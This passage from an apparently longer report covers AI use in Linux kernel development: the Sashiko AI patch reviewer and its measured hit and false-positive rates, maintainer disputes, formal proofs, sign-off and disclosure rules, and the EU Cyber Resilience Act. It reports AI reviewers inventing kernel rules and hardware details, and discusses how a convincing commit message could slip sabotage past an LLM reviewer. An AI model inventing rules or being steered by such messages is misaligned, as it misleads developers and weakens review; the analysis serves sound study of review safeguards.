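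Acceptance is also easier to measure on GitHub than in the kernel. A pull request is visibly merged, closed or open. A kernel patch may reappear as a third version under a new title, or a maintainer may ignore it, and neither leaves a clear rejection. Release statistics include only accepted patches, so a researcher who wanted a kernel acceptance rate would have to follow each patch through the mailing lists and match its versions.

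Tom's Hardware points out that the kernel project also has more staff and a higher barrier to entry than most open-source projects. Those advantages should help its maintainers refuse bad patches. But mistakes in the kernel are harder to undo. Accepting a patch after 18 minutes may be reasonable for a small website, but would be alarming if the patch changed how the kernel shares memory between processors.

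GitHub datasets, like the kernel's patch record, miss code that a person copied from an LLM and submitted as their own, because researchers identify agents' work by traces such as account names, branch names and signatures. The results therefore describe only agents that people used openly in 2025, and today's models are considerably more capable.

A researcher could use the roughly 820 tagged commits in version 7.2 to test safety more directly. The researcher would match each one with several untagged commits of similar size from the same subsystem, then wait and use the Fixes tags to count how many in each group later needed a repair. If 5% of the untagged commits needed one within two years and the rate for tagged commits were 7.5%, about 62 tagged commits would need repairs, rather than the 41 expected at the untagged rate. That difference is probably large enough to detect.

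Concealed AI use among the untagged commits would make the groups look more alike than they are. If developers searched tagged commits harder for bugs, the AI-assisted work would look worse. The researcher would also need to record each author's experience, since a faulty patch may be due more to a newcomer's inexperience than to the tool. With those precautions, the study could begin now on commits already public, but it will be harder to repeat for versions after 7.3.

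## What AI reviewers find that people missed

Developers can also use Fixes tags to test an AI reviewer. They give it the faulty commit that a tag names and check whether it reports the bug. Roman Gushchin did this with Sashiko, which began reviewing patches on the main kernel mailing list in March 2026.

### How Sashiko reviews a patch

In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that the speed of large open-source projects has always depended on how fast people can review code, not how fast they can write it. Google pays for Sashiko's computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project.

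Sashiko first applies the patch to a copy of the kernel source. It then has an LLM go through the patch many times, with a different task each time and with notes on the subsystem where they exist. The description of the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* lists eleven stages, which fall into four groups:

1. In the first two stages, the LLM works out what the patch is for, looks for flaws in the basic idea, and checks whether the code does what the commit message claims.
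2. In each of the next five, it looks for one kind of fault. It traces the order in which the code runs, including what happens after an error, then checks the use of memory, the locks, security and the way the code operates hardware.
3. Three stages shorten the list. The LLM merges duplicates, weighs each concern against the reasons for dismissing it, and keeps only what survives a check against the code. It then tries once more to filter out false positives and estimates how serious the remaining problems are.
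4. In the last stage, it writes the findings up as a polite e-mail, with comments under the lines concerned.

If the engineer's network-card fix doesn't release a lock when the card fails to respond, the LLM has two good chances to notice, when it traces errors and when it checks locks. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, people found far more security flaws when they were asked to look for them. Sashiko asks the LLM to look for them in every patch, which it can do without getting tired.

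Discarding doubtful findings also discards some real ones. Gushchin told Lorenzo Stoakes that Chris Mason's original review prompts heavily emphasized avoiding false positives, and that reviews using them missed real problems as a result.

### A thousand bugs that got past people

Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, reported that Sashiko, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53% of an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs identified through Fixes tags. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000. The figure had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier, and he credited the improvement to better models, a better sequence of stages and better notes. He did not expect it to reach 100%, because some bugs, such as tricky build failures and slowdowns, are nearly impossible to spot by reading.

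That result is impressive, since these were real bugs that somebody later had to fix. But it can't show that Sashiko is "already above the human level" in some sense, as the project's description says. The description's reason is that people had let all of the bugs through, but Gushchin's sample contains only bugs that people missed, so people were bound to score zero. A sample of bugs that people caught and Sashiko missed would give the opposite result.

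Suppose contributors submit 5,000 faults and human reviewers stop 4,000 of them. The other 1,000 enter the kernel, and a test like Gushchin's can include only those. If Sashiko catches 53% of every kind of fault, 1,000 faults get through with people alone, 2,350 with the tool alone and 470 with both. But nobody has measured Sashiko's catch rate on the faults that people stop, and the result for the tool alone depends mostly on that rate.

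| Tool's rate on the 4,000 faults people stop | Get through: people alone | Get through: tool alone | Get through: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 3,670 | 470 |
| 53% | 1,000 | 2,350 | 470 |
| 87% | 1,000 | 990 | 470 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 670 | 470 |

A project that replaced its reviewers with the tool would let more faults through than before unless the tool caught about 87% of the faults people now stop. A project that adds the tool to human review doesn't need to know this rate, provided people review as carefully as they did. If they relax, the project loses some of the benefit. In this example, people could miss 28% of the faults they now stop before the combination did worse than people alone, assuming the tool also caught 53% of those newly missed faults.

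Gushchin's result also leaves out Sashiko's other findings on the same commits. A tool that raised twenty concerns about every patch would find many bugs but still be useless. Gushchin acknowledged that false positives were much harder to measure and asked for a set of commits that experts had confirmed as correct. Stoakes doubted that any commits in the kernel were perfect, including his own.

### Some of what people catch

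The closest thing to a measurement of the missing 4,000 concerns design problems. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 79 of them from 72 patch series for memory management. Human reviewers had raised all 79, and the version merged into the mainline reflected the outcome.

For example, one discussion in the paper is about a patch that had to clear a large block of memory. Two kernel functions could do it. One is faster, while the other pauses regularly so other programs can run. Both clear the memory correctly, so someone looking only for bugs has nothing to report, but the wrong choice could make a busy machine respond slowly.

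Counting partial matches as half, Sashiko scored 36% on these problems, and only about 15% of what it reported matched a problem on the list. Correct findings that no human had raised counted as non-matches, so some of the rest may have been correct. A tool that the researchers built to search earlier review discussions for similar decisions scored 41%, at about half the cost. Every tool in this comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so Sashiko might have done better or worse with the model Google uses.

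If the 36% rate held for all 4,000 faults, about 3,000 would get through with the tool alone. That is probably too pessimistic, because developers consider AI reviewers weakest at design. But design questions are a large part of review. Zhou and colleagues had three LLMs classify 600 memory-management discussions, and about 60% involved at least one choice between plausible designs.

### How often the findings are right

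Developers at the May 2026 summit on storage, filesystems and memory management compared their experience with AI reviews. In about 1,500 e-mail threads containing such reviews, about 85% of the findings were true and 10% were false. The Linux Foundation's description of Sashiko gives a similar estimate, with false positives "well within 20% range" and most of those debatable.

Participants also said that AI reviewers did worse on large patch series. In June, Michael Tsirkin went through Sashiko's review of his 37-patch series and concluded that most of its complaints came from not taking the whole series into account. For example, it reported a missing optimisation that a later patch added. Tsirkin regretted that he could not reply and have Sashiko reassess its findings.

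A second run on the same patch can also produce different findings, so an author who has dealt with every comment may post a new version and get new comments on lines that have not changed.

The third weakness, a tendency to believe the patch's description, is the most worrying for sabotage. The Minnesota researchers' method relied on a commit message that described a harmless repair, and any LLM can now write a convincing one. Sashiko compares the code with the message, but that is a poor defence if the message influences how the LLM reads the code. Sashiko's developers could test for this by withholding the message from some review passes and seeing whether the findings change.

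Maintainers disagree sharply about how often Sashiko is wrong. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, accepted that it found bugs but estimated that roughly 80–90% of its findings were false positives. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that roughly 80–90% of the findings he had seen were true. He said he trusted its feedback significantly more than human reviews and had seen it find many real bugs in patches that already had a Reviewed-by line.

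Both men were giving impressions, but both may be roughly right about the patches they see. Kozlowski copied his complaint to the mailing list for devicetree, the format that describes a board's hardware to the kernel. An LLM can't compare such a description with the board, and AI reviewers are known to invent hardware details. Maintainers may also disagree about whether a correct but trivial remark counts as a true finding or as noise.

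In the same thread, Laurent Pinchart pointed out that inexperienced human reviewers also make useless comments, but that they learn from the replies and an LLM does not. People can partly make up for this. According to Gushchin, Mason improved the AI reviews in bpf and several other subsystems by reading developers' replies and adjusting the prompts. This takes an experienced developer's time in every subsystem.

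### Morton and Stoakes

Four days after the announcement, Andrew Morton, who then ran memory management, wrote that he would not apply a patch series unless its author had resolved or convincingly refuted all of Sashiko's questions. He also would not take a series that Sashiko could not apply to its copy of the kernel.

Stoakes asked him not to do this. He did not oppose Sashiko, which had already found bugs in one of his own series. But in his experience about half of its comments were noise, and one review of his work included an invented rule about a common kernel warning. He did not want to have to explain every comment he ignored. The condition about applying patches made even less sense to him. He had spent a 13-hour day revising three series, and Sashiko could not apply two of them, although they applied to the memory-management tree.

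Pedro Falcato, another developer, found it almost insulting that a patch might need an AI's approval when the rules did not require a human expert's review. Morton replied that very little unreviewed code got through in practice. For him, the first rule was not to add bugs, and a 50% hit rate was high enough to justify checking the AI's output. He thought slower development and less code would be a good trade for fewer bugs.

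Morton then counted the replies to his e-mails that mentioned Sashiko. In 22 replies the author said the patch needed changes, in two the author said it did not, and one was unclear. A few more authors said other code needed changing, and between 10 and 15 had not answered. Stoakes added ten silent authors to the total and got 22 out of 35, or 63%. He also objected that this figure was only the share of reviews with at least one valid point.

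Stoakes could be right that half the comments were noise and Morton right that nearly every review was worth reading, because reviews average more than one finding. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Brian Exelbierd (2026) extracted 466 findings from 204 memory-management reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If each finding has an even chance of being right, independently of the others, a review with two findings has a 75% chance of containing at least one valid finding, and a review with three has an 88% chance. Morton's figure, 22 of the 25 authors who gave him an answer, is also 88%.

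The remaining disagreement was about who should read the AI reviews. An author who checks two or three comments and fixes one real bug has used her time well. But Stoakes pointed out that only an expert could judge some of the more complicated reports, and that a newcomer might keep revising a patch to fix nonexistent problems until a reviewer told them to stop. Jakub Kicinski saw something similar in networking, where people reacted immediately to the public AI reviews and often changed their patches to follow incorrect suggestions.

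Stoakes proposed that the maintainers of each part of memory management decide how to use the tool, that authors need not answer every comment, and that maintainers consider only serious findings they can confirm quickly. Morton described a different routine in the thread *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* (2026). The author would wait 24 hours after posting, read the AI review, perhaps prepare a new version, and repeat.

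Both wanted authors to deal with more of the problems before a maintainer had to. Morton thought it would be much better if people could use Sashiko privately. Version 0.2.5 now allows this by reviewing a developer's commits on her own computer without sending any e-mail. This should help experienced authors most, because running the review privately doesn't teach a beginner how to judge the findings. Somebody also has to pay for the LLM.

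Morton's condition did not become a general rule. In late May, Morton (2026), in *[PATCH 00/16] lib/cpumask*, told a contributor that he knew of no team that had made Sashiko mandatory, "but boy it's helpful". Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, reported in July that a dispute over Sashiko had led Torvalds to declare that Linux was not an anti-AI project.

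### Other people's old bugs

Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it can report bugs that were there before the patch, and it might report the same bug to everyone who changes code nearby. Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, wondered whether these reports, rather than false positives, were annoying maintainers.

He found almost no repetition. Across 16 subsystems, only one pair of findings was similar enough to count as a repeat, and both were about similar patches by the same author. Old bugs made up about 9% of the findings in memory management. They didn't appear in 81% of the reviews, but in the other 19% they took up more than a quarter of the text on average and added about 19 lines. So the engineer with the three-line network-card fix could receive a long report about a bug someone else introduced in 2009.

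Exelbierd's program sorted the findings by looking for phrases such as "not introduced by this patch", so it would have missed old bugs that Sashiko described in other words. It did not check whether the findings were correct. Kicinski had a very different impression in networking, where he thought most of the bugs Sashiko found had nothing to do with the patch. Networking has many old drivers, which may explain much of the difference. Sashiko also seemed to him much better at spotting bugs than the networking team's own AI reviewer, which the team had told not to report existing problems.

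But some of these reports may be the most valuable to users. In May, Kiryl Shutsemau of Meta sent fixes for six old memory-management bugs that Sashiko had found while reviewing his work on a new feature. Tsirkin's series turned up four more.

In Pebblebed's analysis, bugs stayed in the kernel for about two years on average, and a few lasted twenty. These figures probably understate how long bugs last because they cover only bugs that have been fixed. Bugs introduced in 2025 that are already in the data must have been short-lived, and the longer-lived ones from that year will be counted only once they are fixed.

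AI review could at first raise the average lifetime of fixed bugs even as the kernel improves. If developers use Sashiko's reports to fix hundreds of bugs from 2006, each one enters the data with a lifetime of twenty years. The age of the bugs fixed each year is therefore a poor measure of how well review works now.

As Kicinski complained, nobody feels responsible for much of this old code. Sending these findings to a separate list would at least spare the engineer who last touched the file from having to deal with them. Someone would still have to work through the list, and if it were public, it would also help attackers find unfixed security holes.

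### When an AI reviews an AI's patch

People probably introduced most of the bugs in Gushchin's sample, since few AI-written patches had entered the kernel by March 2026. The human authors and reviewers missed these bugs, but an LLM found more than half of them. That suggests it is valuable to have a reviewer who works differently from the author, which for an AI-written patch means a human.

An AI author and an AI reviewer could miss the same faults. If both have learned the same false rule about a chip, the author will write code that follows it and the reviewer will approve the code. An author may also run an AI reviewer privately and fix everything it finds before posting the patch. That is good practice, but the remaining faults are then mostly ones this reviewer can't detect, so a clean result from the same tool on the mailing list adds little evidence that the patch is correct. And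 an LLM reviewer that tends to accept the claims in commit messages may be especially likely to accept them when an LLM wrote the message.

But a model can still catch its own mistakes. Checking one lock is a narrower task than writing a driver, and Stoakes found that LLMs did better the more narrowly he defined the problem. Sashiko's separate passes may also direct the LLM to an error path it ignored when it wrote the code.

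As with human reviewers, a second review adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. If each run of Sashiko independently had a 53% chance of catching any given fault, two runs together would catch 78% of faults. The variation between runs suggests that a second run helps, but probably by less than this calculation implies, since some faults are harder to catch than others.

Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that Kicinski's team was running several leading models on each networking patch to weed out invented findings. The results depend heavily on how the team combines the models' findings. If two models each catch 53% of faults independently, keeping only the findings both report would catch 28% of the faults. Keeping every finding that either reports would catch 78%, but would also let in everything either model invents.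 Having one model check the other's findings against the code could give a better balance.

Nobody has published a direct test of shared blind spots in kernel patches. In a simple design, two different models would write patches for the same tasks, researchers would identify the faults through testing and expert reading, and each model would review both sets. If each model missed more faults in its own patches than equally difficult faults in the other's, kernel maintainers would have good reason to require review by a different model or a person. Since October, however, maintainers often can't tell which model wrote a patch, or whether a model wrote it at all.

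### What a proof can replace

A second LLM's approval is still a judgement that may be wrong. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, written so that another program can check each step. If every step passes, it doesn't matter whether a person or an LLM wrote the proof, or what blind spots the writer had.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the libraries first, so trying to prove that code is safe is also a way to find bugs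 in it.

One of the results concerns a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, a reviewer no longer needs to look for such errors, and neither does Sashiko. But the limits leave a lot unproved:

- A longer input than the proof covers could still cause a crash.
- A single-threaded program does one thing at a time. The kernel does many at once, which allows the kind of bug that Gong and colleagues studied.
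- Other software may use the library in ways that the test programs do not.
- A program can avoid memory errors and still do the wrong thing. The 2003 backdoor gave an attacker control of the computer without causing one.

Any such proof also relies on assumptions about the compiler and the processor. If the code operates a device, someone has to describe that device mathematically, and the description can miss the same quirks as a software simulation. A proof could show that the network card's driver releases its lock on every path, even when the card never responds, but not that a real card wakes up.

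With a proof, reviewers can therefore read the statement it establishes instead of some of the code. An LLM that misses a case in the code may miss the same case in the statement, and the checker will accept a correct proof of an incomplete statement. Still, a maintainer can check the statement "the driver always releases this lock" much more easily than she can check the driver. She could also keep that statement through hundreds of later patches, have an AI update the proof for each one, and closely read any patch for which the AI failed to do so.

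The best candidates for proof in the kernel are probably parts that do little besides transform data, such as the code that unpacks xz files. A proof that this code never writes outside its own memory would be valuable because attackers often exploit such writes. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, who added a backdoor to xz during the build and could have left the proven code unchanged.

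## Who answers for a patch

If the network-card fix stops some cards from waking up, their owners need a person who will deal with the problem, even if one AI wrote the fix and another approved it. Few kernel developers dispute that, but since 2025 they have argued about what this person must promise and how much she must disclose about the tools she used.

### What a sign-off certifies

The Signed-off-by line began as a response to a lawsuit. In March 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, claiming that IBM had put code from Unix, an older operating system, into Linux. SCO never proved its claims about Linux, but kernel developers had to search mailing-list archives back to 1992 to show where disputed code came from. In May 2004 Torvalds proposed that everyone who wrote a patch or passed it on should add a line with their name, so that the kernel's change history would record each patch's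 origin.

By adding the line, a person agrees to the Developer's Certificate of Origin. She certifies one of three things:

- She created the patch, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
- It is based on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable licence.
- Someone else who certified one of these gave it to her, and she has not changed it.

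She also accepts that the project will keep a public record of her contribution indefinitely. She does not have to use her legal name. A contributor who had believed otherwise acknowledged this in April 2026 in the thread *add optional Acted-By trailer*.

Someone who signs the certificate does not promise that the code is correct or that they will repair it. The kernel's licence also disclaims any warranty, as far as the law allows. If the engineer's fix damaged somebody's card, her signature would probably give the owner no legal claim against her.

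When developers say that somebody must answer for a patch, they usually mean more than the certificate. The signer risks her reputation, because her name stays in the history next to the mistake. By custom, she also has to fix what she broke. If she doesn't, maintainers can remove the patch and be less receptive to her next one, but they have no stronger sanction. If she has disappeared, the maintainer who signed below her has to fix it.

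An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot take on legal responsibility. It has no career to damage, and its operator can replace a discredited account in minutes. But it can often repair a faulty patch if someone is still running it and checks the result.

Even the legal part of a sign-off is harder to certify for AI-written code. The Linux Foundation tells developers to make sure that their tool's terms don't restrict its output and that the output contains no one else's copyrighted material. Corbet reported in 2025 that Michal Hocko, a memory-management developer, had asked how maintainers were supposed to know this. Levin answered that the submitter's sign-off was meant to cover it. Corbet was not much reassured, because submitters can't judge this any better than maintainers can. The engineer can hardly know whether a model learned her three lines from someone else's driver. Copying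 scarcely matters at that length, though it might in a new driver of 5,000 lines.

### The first AI rules

Two proposals from July 2025 started the argument. David Alan Gilbert suggested a Generated-by line for patches generated by any tool, including long-accepted ones like Coccinelle. Levin wanted to name the LLM in a Co-developed-by line, which normally credits a human co-author, but said an LLM must not add a Signed-off-by line.

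Vlastimil Babka, another memory-management developer, thought Levin's proposal premature. He feared that if the kernel adopted instructions for AI tools without a policy for the people using them, everyone would conclude that it now welcomed patches made with those tools. Kees Cook opposed a ban as "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Konstantin Ryabitsev, who looks after the kernel's development infrastructure, argued in the thread on Gilbert's proposal, *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), that disclosure belonged in the cover letter, the message that introduces a patch series. He was open to a standard footer there that people could search for in the archives. Most developers then preferred a tag in the patch itself.

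At the Maintainers Summit in December, maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. According to It's FOSS, Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, first put the rules into the kernel's introductory file. Corbet worried that they would grow until they dominated a file intended for humans, and suggested a separate document. He said he would accept it if nobody objected, and later reported that nobody had. The document, released with version 7.0, says that AI agents "MUST NOT" add a Signed-off-by line. The person who submits the patch has to review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility, which is considerably more than the 2004 certificate requires.

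A second document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers tools of every kind. Hansen (2026), in *Documentation*, presented it in January as a clarification of old expectations, with "fundamentally no new or unique rules". It applies when a tool has created a meaningful amount of a contribution, but exempts spelling corrections, renamed variables and automatic formatting. Otherwise, contributors should say which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts.

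Contributors must also understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, a maintainer may reject the patch series without detailed review. Maintainers may also refuse tool-generated work outright, ask for extra tests, or review it after everything else. The kernel therefore has no single policy on accepting AI-written code, and how the engineer's driver is received depends on who maintains its subsystem.

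Torvalds had pressed for this general approach. In November 2025, he wrote in the thread *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content* that the rule should not treat AI as special and should just ask people to explain how they had used a tool. Stoakes objected that calling LLMs just another tool amounted to saying the kernel was immune to the flood of bad AI patches. Torvalds replied in January that people who send such patches will never label them, so documentation can only be for "good actors".

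### The end of Assisted-by

At first the Assisted-by line had to name the AI tool and the version of its model. In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a filesystem maintainer, proposed replacing both with the letters "LLM", because the names gave companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. Jeff Layton, another filesystem developer, proposed dropping the requirement entirely in *remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He wrote that not everyone followed the rule and that nobody had made clear what the information was for.

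Kroah-Hartman did want the tag. He replied in the same thread that it would signal that someone was using an LLM, so that he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected that someone had left the tag out, he could ask, he wrote, "and if they lie, well, that's on them". But he could seldom prove the lie. In the discussion of Brauner's proposal, one developer said that contributors to memory management had probably denied using an LLM despite many obvious signs, but that there was no definite proof. Brauner suggested dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting each subsystem set its own.

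Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, was nervous about applying even the shorter version without a consensus. He also mentioned a maintainer who was removing the tags from patches before accepting them. Ryabitsev had been trying a more informative form that showed whether the LLM had helped with the design, the code or the tests. The plain version was chosen, and for a while Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* called only for "Assisted-by: LLM", with the names of any specialised analysis tools.

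On October 8, about 30 invited developers met in Prague for the 2026 Maintainers Summit and agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports the figures they had. Through the seventh release candidate of version 7.3, 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains graphics drivers, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used LLMs. Some had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the requirement or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed of using the tools and that a compulsory tag might scare them off.

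If LLMs had helped with half of the 18,533 changes, which is near the top of Kicinski's estimate for networking, then 44% of the untagged changes would also have been AI-assisted, and a missing tag would have been almost no evidence of human work. The tag was still informative when present, and Shuah Khan told the summit that she found it useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Contributors who wanted that help would have an obvious reason to add the tag falsely.

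The share of changes with the tag had also doubled since version 7.2. Unless the increase came only from more AI use, developers dropped the tag just as contributors were learning to add it.

Levin posted the patch to remove the requirement the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported removing it. The change was still a proposal on October 16 but has since taken effect. The current Linux kernel documentation has no section on Assisted-by, and its instructions for AI agents no longer tell them to add the tag. It still bans AI sign-offs and holds the human fully responsible.

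Authors are still supposed to explain how they made a patch. Summit attendees suggested doing this in the cover letter, much as Ryabitsev had in 2025, and agreed that the commit message need not contain this information. Under the general guidelines, which Linuxiac reported would stay unchanged, it should appear in both. A single patch normally has no cover letter. The engineer can instead write a note below the line that separates the commit message from the code, but Git discards that note when the maintainer applies the patch.

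The same document now gives agents a nine-step procedure for finding and fixing bugs. For any nontrivial bug, the agent has to try to write a reproducer, as Starovoitov demands for bpf, and stop if the bug looks false. It has to report anything it could not build or test, and must never send anything itself. The agent may check its repair with the reproducer or by "re-running a complete analysis", but a second analysis by the same model can repeat the first one's mistake.

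### Tools, understanding and the origin of bugs

Laurent Pinchart, a media-driver developer, did not want to lose the tag without a replacement. He argued in October that the kernel project still needed to set clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds answered that by this logic Pinchart should give up compilers and write his patches in assembly language, to prove that he understood them. He wrote that the project would not make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs, because competence does not depend on which tools someone uses.

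His comparison with compilers holds only in part. Reviewers read the source code a person wrote and rarely check the compiler's output, because compilers are very reliable. But they have to read an LLM's output. In a 2025 message that Zack Brown (2027) quotes in *Zack's Kernel News*, Torvalds conceded that AI makes the result "potentially much more subtle", though he did not consider the problem new. And if documentation is for good actors, as he told Stoakes in January, then Pinchart has a point. Honest contributors would follow a clear disclosure rule, which would help reviewers plan their work even if dishonest contributors ignored it.

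Torvalds is right that the submitter has to understand the patch, and this matters more than disclosing the tool. An engineer who has traced every path through her three-line patch can answer for it wherever it came from. Disclosing the tool would not make a submitter who cannot explain the patch any more useful to the maintainer. But understanding is harder to check than a disclosure tag. The documents describe no test for it beyond the maintainer's questions, and a contributor can have an LLM answer those.

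LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post from outside the project, argues that when terrible defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether LLM-generated code introduced them. For a single defect this is a modest loss, because a developer can still find the faulty commit, the people who signed it and usually the e-mail discussion, which is what she needs to fix it.

The greater loss is the ability to find many related patches at once. In the 2025 debate, Cook thought a tag would help if developers ever had to track down everything a particular tool had produced, and Steven Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in its bugs. After the Minnesota affair, developers could collect the university's patches by the senders' addresses and reread them all. If someone discovered that one model regularly left out the same security check, developers couldn't find its patches this way, because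 no address identifies them. The short form of the tag had already removed the model's name in the summer, so most of this ability was gone before Prague. Nine in ten changes were untagged, so any list would have been badly incomplete anyway.

Developers created the sign-off so that nobody would again have to search old e-mails to learn where code came from. Under the new arrangement, they will have to search them again to learn what part AI played in a patch. Searching is far easier than it was in 2004, and an agent could match commits to cover letters, but either can find only what authors chose to disclose.

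LPAR also argues that hiding which parts are AI-generated will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated material gets no copyright and applicants for registration have to disclose it. That seems exaggerated. A company that made a proprietary version of the kernel would still be copying millions of lines that people wrote before LLMs existed, and those people could object. The argument would be stronger for a new subsystem that came almost entirely from an LLM.

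The post's third complaint is about who can take part. It quotes LWN's report from the summit, where Torvalds said it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute. He ends each of his own LLM sessions on a separate project with a couple of hours of clean-up, which is more than a free account allows. Asked whether such costs would shut out talented newcomers, he replied that the kernel project wanted only serious developers, and that being serious included having enough resources. But money is a poor sign of who will answer for a patch. The owner of an obscure card may be the best person to maintain its driver and have no budget for AI.

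### When the real work moves to reviewers

Hildenbrand had asked for something narrower in April, a note at the front of the memory-management documentation (Hildenbrand (2026), in *[PATCH] docs/mm*). This was the same unfinished guide that Corbet's silent newcomer had tried to fill with machine-generated text. The note says that the guide must reflect reality, so its writers need a detailed understanding. It adds that LLM-generated documentation from people without that understanding "shifts the real work onto reviewers", who will reject it without further comment. At least eight other developers endorsed the wording, among them Stoakes, Hocko and Babka.

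Documentation is an especially bad case because compilers and tests don't catch a wrong paragraph about locking, as they might a wrong patch to a driver. Only someone who already knows the subject can catch the mistake, and that person could often have written the paragraph in the time it takes to check it, so a newcomer's patch may save them no time.

The note does not forbid people who know memory management from using LLMs. An expert who corrects an LLM's draft has done the reviewers' hardest work before they see it. The rule therefore depends on what the author knows, which fits Torvalds's view better than the note's blunt tone suggests. The note also asks new contributors to approach the maintainers early, so that the maintainers can find out what they know. A short conversation before anyone has generated forty pages takes much less time than a review afterwards. It is also fairer to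 newcomers, who can find out whether the work is wanted before doing it.

### A ban and a human in the loop

Other projects have set different rules. Posch wrote in October that most open-source projects had banned or heavily restricted LLM-based contributions, though she gave no count.

In June 2025, the QEMU project banned any contribution that it believes contains or derives from AI-generated content. Its software imitates whole computers and is closely tied to the kernel's support for virtual machines. The project uses the same certificate of origin as the kernel but draws the opposite conclusion from it, holding that the copyright and licence status of AI output is too unsettled for a contributor to certify credibly. Developers may still use AI to research a programming interface or look for a bug, provided none of its output ends up in the patch.

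That exception deals with an objection Ted Ts'o has made to loosely worded bans. In LWN's *Quote of the week*, he points out that kernel developers have used neural networks since 2018 to pick fixes for the stable versions. Anyone who rejected all code built with AI help would have to go back to a kernel from the time of Debian 8. QEMU's rule covers only the text of a contribution, so it would allow developers to use a model to choose among patches people wrote.

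The LLVM compiler project adopted a "human in the loop" policy in January 2026. Contributors may use any tool, but they have to read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to, and they count as the authors. They should be confident that the result deserves a reviewer's time. The policy forbids agents from acting in the project's spaces without a person's approval, and it forbids using AI for tasks marked as suitable for beginners. LLVM also asks contributors to label substantial AI-generated content so that reviewers have an easier job, not to track which parts of LLVM came from an AI.

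The kernel's position since October is close to LLVM's, with less emphasis on labels and more freedom for each maintainer. QEMU's ban protects best against a future copyright claim, if people obey it. It also gives reviewers a simple reason to close an obviously generated patch. But it depends on honesty even more than the Assisted-by tag did, because a contributor who used an LLM can get the patch accepted only by hiding that. LLVM's rule gives honest contributors no reason to hide their LLM use, but reviewers can't tell whether they read the code before submitting it. No study has compared how many faults get through under the two policies, and the projects differ too much in size and purpose for a simple comparison of their bug counts to be fair.

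### Who answers to the customer

A power company whose substation controller fails will call the manufacturer rather than look up the patch's Signed-off-by line. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives companies that sell products containing software a legal duty to answer for that software, including free software that other people wrote.

The Act's reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The rules also cover products that were already on the market.

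Most of the remaining duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to choose their products' components carefully, including the kernel, and provide security updates for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainers and share any fix they have written. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

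The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but do not sell it as manufacturers. The Linux Foundation is probably one. A steward must keep a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It faces no fines. The Act does not cover individuals who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for, so the engineer's sign-off does not make her answerable to a European regulator.

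All these duties are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty patch. They give manufacturers a strong reason to care who understands the kernel code they ship, since 24 hours is very little time to find someone who does. In a 2025 conference talk that LWN reported, Kobayashi said that the Civil Infrastructure Platform's base system would serve as a sort of shelter for manufacturers and help them provide the required updates. But only five people work on the platform's kernels. Manufacturers could respond to the Act by paying for more people to do this work, or they could have agents write repairs and send them all to the maintainers, as the law will in a sense require. Using agents is cheaper for each company but would lengthen the maintainers' queue.

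### Signing hundreds of patches

Maintainers already sign far more patches than they can remember. Kicinski signed off on 991 patches by other people in the 70 days of the 6.19 cycle, or about 20 per working day. If he had done nothing else for eight hours a day, he would have had 24 minutes for each, and nobody expects him to explain every line of them a year later.

The maintainer's signature is useful because he knows or can look up who wrote a patch, who reviewed it and what they argued about, and he can ask them. He answers for how the patch got into the kernel, and relies on an author who can answer for its contents. This works well when 991 patches come from several hundred people who each know a few of them closely. If 300 of them came from one person with a team of agents, the maintainer would have only that person to ask about those 300.

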